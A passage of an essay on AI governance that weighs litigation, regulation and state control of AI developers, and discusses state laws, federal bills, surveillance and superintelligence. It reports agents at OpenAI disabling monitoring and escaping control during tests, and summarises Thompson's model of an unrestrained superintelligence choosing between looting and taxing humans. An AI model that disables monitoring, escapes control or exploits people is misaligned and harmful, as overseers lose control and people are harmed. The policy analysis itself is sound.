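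A state is harder to outspend than an injured individual, and it can investigate before it sues. The attorney general served a subpoena in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. If true, this is good evidence for Ramakrishnan's view that outsiders can't rely on developers to volunteer bad news.

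The complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A rival's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it to publish less.

The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a million users were misled and each counted as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The orders may matter more, since they could impose something like a safety regime on one company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified. Selective prosecution is the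 main form of dictatorship to fear here, especially because California's attorney general is an elected politician, but the risk is limited because the attorney general must persuade a judge.

### Private regulators with public licences

Two proposals would put private bodies between the courts and a government agency. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) would require developers to buy regulatory services from private regulators licensed by the government. The government would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find technical methods of meeting them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the developers buying these services.

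Officials would not have to write technical rules they may not understand, but developers could shop for the most lenient regulator. Before 2008, banks similarly paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and received grades that were far too high. To prevent this, the licensing authority would have to recognise a lax regulator and shut it down, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Because developers must buy a regulator's services and the government can revoke a regulator's licence, this proposal is closer to regulation than to litigation.

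Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary regime in which developers could seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball's main worry about a central regulator is that it would become a "legal chokepoint" for interest groups. For example, a licensed profession might lobby for a rule that one of its members must review any AI output that competes with its work, and the harm from that rule would count as dictatorship in this tradeoff.

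But if the certifier is lax, the protection from lawsuits leaves victims of misuse with no claim and little in exchange. Total losses fall only if certification prevents more harm than the lawsuits it replaces would have. Developers' incentive to join also depends on how much they fear being sued, so Ball's scheme would work best in a legal system fairly close to the one Weil wants.

### State laws and federal bills

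The main US measures range from disclosure to government approval of new models. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with over $500m in revenue |
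| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, wider liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

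California's SB 53 works more like litigation, although the state laws look like regulation on paper. No state inspectors visit developers under the law, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, by going to court, for up to $1 million per violation. People injured by a breach have no right to sue under the law, although the evidence from stock markets favours private enforcement of public rules.

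SB 53 helps with the problem Ramakrishnan identified, because it penalises developers for hiding incidents that they would be tempted to hide for fear of lawsuits. It also makes broken promises easier to prove, since a court can compare a developer's published framework with what the company did. Ramakrishnan notes that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for developers to prepare for cyberattacks and other crimes that a model might commit without human direction. But California's case against OpenAI, as Xinhua describes it, relies on two much more general legal claims. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, so breaches of SB 53 could still be part of the case.

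The New York fine also reaches $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer covered. It is probably enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but far too small to make it delay a profitable model. However, the laws mostly require documents and reports, so they give officials few chances to extort companies or play favourites. Illinois goes further with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. Under the White House Accord, developers are only asked to promise such audits.

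The federal bills would give the state much more power. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act looks mildest because it sets no binding standards, but this could make it riskier in one respect, since officials who can block a model without applying a fixed standard have more discretion to abuse.

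Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is the natural remedy for harms too large for any court to compensate, because it can stop a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. Neither side's proposal in the tort debate can do that reliably. Weil objects that regulators would have to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts disagree about both, and that developers have little reason to keep improving safety once they have approval. Officials could also delay a licence for reasons unrelated to safety.

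The SAFE AI Act combines several strategies, including placing evaluators inside companies and holding developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. There is no record yet of how officials would use these powers, so estimates of how much disorder they would remove and how much abuse they would permit are guesses.

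### Government projects and government pressure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up can safely handle AI far more capable than humans. He feared that private companies would fail to stop China from stealing their work and would cause accidents by racing each other. He predicted that the US government would be running a national AI project by about 2027 or 2028, probably through an arrangement like its contracts with Boeing and Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation. He trusted constitutional checks and a military chain of command more than he trusted the head of a company.

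Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine object to this kind of centralisation in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) because whoever controls the project would have extraordinary power. They compare advanced AI to oil in countries whose rulers live off the revenue and neglect their people. A government that could get labour and revenue from machines would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Drago and Laine would rather reduce the risk of catastrophe with technical defences and spread AI widely.

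As with prisons, nationalisation could turn disorder into dictatorship without making anyone safer, since a model that escapes from a government project can do as much damage as one that escapes from a company. It also weakens the other institutions. Weil notes that tort law and most administrative regulation start to break down if the government takes over AI. The comparison is then between a public project with few outside checks and private companies subject to several imperfect checks.

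A state can also coerce a developer without owning it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude, its AI model, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. After they failed to agree, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

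Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

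People will classify this episode differently depending on who they think should set the limits. If a company may refuse to supply tools for mass surveillance, punishing it for refusing is a loss from dictatorship. If elected governments should decide how the military uses what it buys, the department was protecting itself from a supplier that wanted a veto. Any customer can stop buying, so there would be little to classify if the department had done only that. The restriction on contractors is different because it uses state power to take other customers away from Anthropic.

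The department did all this without a licensing law. Under the MONITOR Act, the executive branch could also withhold approval from a developer's next model, which would affect all of the developer's customers.

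## How does AI change the frontier, and where does the model stop working?

Railways pushed the curve outward by increasing the scale and pace of business, and advanced AI should push it further. A single fraudster can run thousands of AI agents at once, and they act faster than any court can follow.

But railways also strengthened the state. *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), by the policy researcher Samuel Hammond, cites a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They found that as railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the bureaucracy grew. This fits the model, because officials do less damage when their superiors can see what they are doing, which makes the curve steeper and a larger state worthwhile.

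AI could make the curve steeper or flatter, depending on whom the government uses it to watch. Using it to check inspectors' decisions for signs of bribery makes state power safer, but using it to track the government's critics makes that power more dangerous.

### Cheaper surveillance

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider what happens once AI can match highly skilled people at most intellectual work. They build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are roughly balanced in strength. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Under a "despotic Leviathan", the state uses AI to monitor and control everyone. Under an "absent Leviathan", private groups adopt AI faster than the state does, and the state loses the authority to govern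 them.

Cheap monitoring could lead to what they call "perfect enforcement". In 2022, the US road-safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, which police usually overlook when human drivers do it. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely, so AI can move an old law to a different point on the diagram without anyone changing its text.

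But better detection doesn't guarantee less disorder. Bullock and colleagues describe a field study in which an AI model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the warnings, and its follow-up was slow and inconsistent. They also note that the US tax authority automated its audits of people claiming a credit for low earners because those returns were simple enough for basic software. More capable AI could check the complicated returns of the rich. In the model's terms, that would be a better use of state power, because rich taxpayers are best able to resist an ordinary audit.

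Hammond predicts in his essay that AI will at first weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies adopt AI faster than governments do and constitutional rights restrain the state more than they restrain private firms. For example, he imagines a nearly perfect lie detector. The US Constitution would protect a suspect who refused to take the test, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. He also expects that governments which see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted to clamp down "in a totalitarian fashion". A country could then swing from the disorder end of the curve to the dictatorship end. This suggests that disorder can lead to dictatorship, though Hammond does not estimate how likely that is.

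Some evidence on the despotic side comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether local police bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the technology worked. The study matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

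When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, public-security purchases of this AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Prefectures with more unrest might have been buying more AI anyway, so the study also estimated the effect using only the unrest it could attribute to local weather. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

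The police's AI purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that tends to set off unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce the effect.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and facial recognition is a much narrower technology than today's AI agents. Their result is also hard to apply to the frontier. A peaceful protest takes nothing from anyone, so suppressing it adds to dictatorship without reducing disorder as the model defines it. The study is good evidence that AI makes repression more effective, but it doesn't show how much crime or fraud the same cameras prevented.

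### The invented industry after AI

Suppose advanced AI arrives in the hypothetical industry described earlier, makes private parties far more dangerous, and multiplies by *m* the damage that officials do with any given power.

| Institution | Disorder before AI | Disorder with AI | Dictatorship with AI | Total if *m* = 1 | Total if *m* = 2 | Total if *m* = 4 | Total if *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
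| Private ordering | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Litigation | 60 | 150 | 10*m* | 160 | 170 | 190 | 210 |
| Regulation | 30 | 80 | 30*m* | 110 | 140 | 200 | 260 |
| State ownership | 15 | 30 | 70*m* | 100 | 170 | 310 | 450 |

Regulation was the efficient institution before AI. If AI makes officials no more harmful (*m* = 1), state ownership becomes efficient, so the new dangers justify a stronger state. If AI doubles the damage officials do, regulation remains efficient, though total losses rise from 60 to 140. If AI quadruples that damage, litigation becomes efficient, and the state should be weaker than it was before AI, even though disorder has at least doubled under every institution.

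The best choice changes where two neighbouring institutions have equal totals. State ownership and regulation tie when *30 + 70m = 80 + 30m*, so *m* = 1.25. Regulation is best when *m* is between 1.25 and 3.5, litigation between 3.5 and 5, and private ordering above 5.

The case for more state power depends on how much of the new private danger each increase in power would remove, not just on how large the danger is. If AI added 100 units of disorder under every institution, because none could prevent the new harm, the best choice of institution would be the same as before.

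Using a single *m* for every institution probably makes state ownership look better than it should. Mass surveillance gives a ministry many more opportunities for abuse than it gives a judge, who has to wait for somebody to bring a case.

### When a company or an AI system acts like a state

The model sorts losses by who causes them. This becomes awkward if a company grows as powerful as a government, because any harm the company does still counts as disorder, even if its control over people resembles a state's. Harm from an AI system that has escaped everyone's control doesn't fit well under either disorder or dictatorship.

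*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that AI already screens job applicants, decides on loans and influences what people read, with little human involvement, so the law should treat it as something that holds power. The paper doesn't claim that these systems are persons or conscious. It calls for checks and balances among the four actors, much as Madison proposed them among departments of government.

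The model could add a third axis for losses from AI systems that nobody controls. The efficient institution would then be the one with the lowest total losses from disorder, dictatorship and uncontrolled AI. But the four institutions would no longer form a neat ranking, because a stronger state does not necessarily have better control over its AI. Requiring a person to approve an agent's riskier actions might reduce losses from uncontrolled AI under any of the four institutions.

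Most of the examples from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't need a third axis. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans is still a bank, and a rejected applicant can sue it. Treating the AI as a separate actor might even help the bank avoid blame.

A worse problem is that the model assumes a state with enough power can restrain private parties. If the police and the army depend on one company's AI, giving them more power may also give the company more power, and disorder might not fall at all.

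Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would happen if nobody could restrain an AI system. He models a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. If people can credibly punish theft, it trades with them. If they can't, but can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, it takes less so that they will stay. If there is no rival, it may still tax people instead of looting them, as a self-interested autocrat would, because people who lose everything stop producing.

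In the last case, looting yields *S* now but only *s* in every later period, while taxing yields *T* each time, with *S > T > s*. If *δ* is the weight the system gives to the next period relative to the present one, it taxes when:

*δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*

Suppose looting yields 100 now and 5 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 20 a year. The system chooses to tax if *δ* is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. In his account, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and it cares little about the future.

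This is reassuring only if the superintelligence needs what people make. Thompson argues that it might, because it would have better uses for its own computing power than producing zinc. But the land and energy that keep people alive also have other uses. If those uses are worth more to the system than what people produce, a more patient system has more reason to get rid of people. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient system to limit the harm it does, but it is unclear what they could offer.

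Even if he is right, permanent rule by a taxing autocrat would be a terrible loss. The frontier could show this loss, but none of the four institutions would do anything about it.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The Russian and Peruvian cases showed the danger of adding up losses at a single moment. AI could make this mistake more harmful by making a bad choice harder to reverse. Beraja and colleagues found that companies produced about 49 percent more software within two years of their first public-security contract awarded after local unrest. Some was for government and some for commercial customers. Government purchases of repressive tools therefore helped pay for better ones. Bullock and colleagues also worry that perfect enforcement would freeze existing laws in place.

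Suppose society loses 60 a year under regulation and 50 under a government AI project. The project also carries a 1 percent chance each year that its leaders seize power, after which society loses 200 a year permanently. The project's expected yearly loss is lower at first, but it passes 60 by the end of the seventh year and reaches about 109 after fifty years.

The model should count expected future losses, which it can do while still minimising a total. But the answer then depends heavily on the yearly chance of a seizure, a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were 0.01 percent, the project would still be ahead after fifty years.

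The risk of irreversible losses is a reason to prefer institutions that a society can later abandon, such as a licensing law that expires unless the legislature renews it. It is not an argument for a weak state, because private parties, like tyrants, can cause such losses, for example by killing people with an engineered pandemic.

### Harm that crosses borders

Each curve covers a single society or sector, but a model released in one country can help criminals in every other country. A government that counts only losses at home will therefore tend to control its developers too little.

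In the table above, when *m* is 4, moving from litigation to regulation adds 80 units of dictatorship and removes 70 of disorder, so the country is better off with litigation. But if regulation would also spare foreigners 30 units of harm, the world as a whole would gain 20. Other governments could make the change worthwhile for the country by offering money or promising similar rules of their own.

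Losses from dictatorship can cross borders too. Beraja and colleagues found that companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a contract that followed unrest, so one government's purchases may help other governments watch their own citizens.

One fix would be to draw a single curve for the whole world, with a world government as its strongest institution. Nobody could escape a bad world government by moving abroad, and in Thompson's model, the chance to leave is what restrains a ruler whom people cannot punish. Agreements between governments are closer to private ordering, since no higher authority enforces them. They should work best among a few countries of similar strength that deal with one another repeatedly, for the same reasons that diamond traders can manage without courts. They will work less well if a single violation could give one country a lasting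 advantage.

### Can anyone regulate AI from the outside?

The model assumes that regulation can reduce disorder. Potts (2025), in *Governing Hyperobjects*, denies this for AI. He argues that to control a system, a regulator has to stand outside it and have a workable model of it. He calls AI a "hyperobject", the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for things, such as global warming, that are so spread out in space and time that nobody can see the whole. In his view, people already live inside AI, so no regulator can control it from outside.

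Potts would instead build rules into the technology, for example with smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), and let people and AI systems govern together. If he is right, regulation and state ownership add dictatorship without reducing disorder, so both lie above the curve.

Potts's argument would also rule out forms of control that already exist. His own example of conventional control is a central bank that measures inflation and adjusts interest rates. The bank is part of the economy and has only a rough model of it, yet it can still influence inflation. His list of hyperobjects includes nuclear waste, which governments regulate. He concedes that any single AI system is easy to locate and regulate, and the laws and bills discussed earlier apply to particular companies and models. An agency can find out whether a company reported an incident without understanding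 AI as a whole.

His objection is more convincing for harms that emerge when many systems interact and no single developer is responsible. Regulators may achieve little against these harms, so the curve would be nearly flat.

### Moving the whole curve inward

According to Djankov and colleagues, governments can, in the medium term, change some of the factors that determine where the curve lies. A measure moves the curve inward only if it reduces one kind of loss without increasing the other. Many proposals fail this test because they give officials new powers.

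Transparency helps if it lets the public see what officials do, but it may not if it gives officials more information about the public. The benefit of openness is also an assumption of the 2003 model, not a measured effect. Bullock and colleagues point to technical methods for sharing particular facts without revealing the rest of the data. A regulator might use them to confirm that a developer had run a safety test without seeing its customers' conversations. That would control the developer just as well and leave officials with less information to misuse. These methods exist, but a government would still have to choose to collect less information than it could.

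Independent audits could reduce the losses from both disorder and dictatorship if auditors examined government uses of AI as well as private ones. But a hostile ministry could choose an auditor that will find fault, just as a developer can choose a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would give them less reason to please either. This argument rests on incentives, and auditors would still need to be able to find dangerous flaws.

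The 71-country study mentioned earlier gives some support for judicial review, but it found only a correlation. Countries with secure property may find it easier to keep their judges independent.

AI also makes judicial review harder. A court needs to know why an agency made a decision, and researchers cannot yet reliably trace how a large model reaches its answers. Even a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the result. If many agencies use the same system, that system can repeat an unlawful decision thousands of times before a judge hears the first case. Courts would be a stronger check if agencies had to keep records of these decisions and suspend a system while a serious challenge was pending.

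Governments could also use AI to supervise their own officials, as they once used the telegraph. But while the nineteenth-century bureaucracy grew, it did not necessarily become more honest, and the politicians supervising officials would also need supervision.
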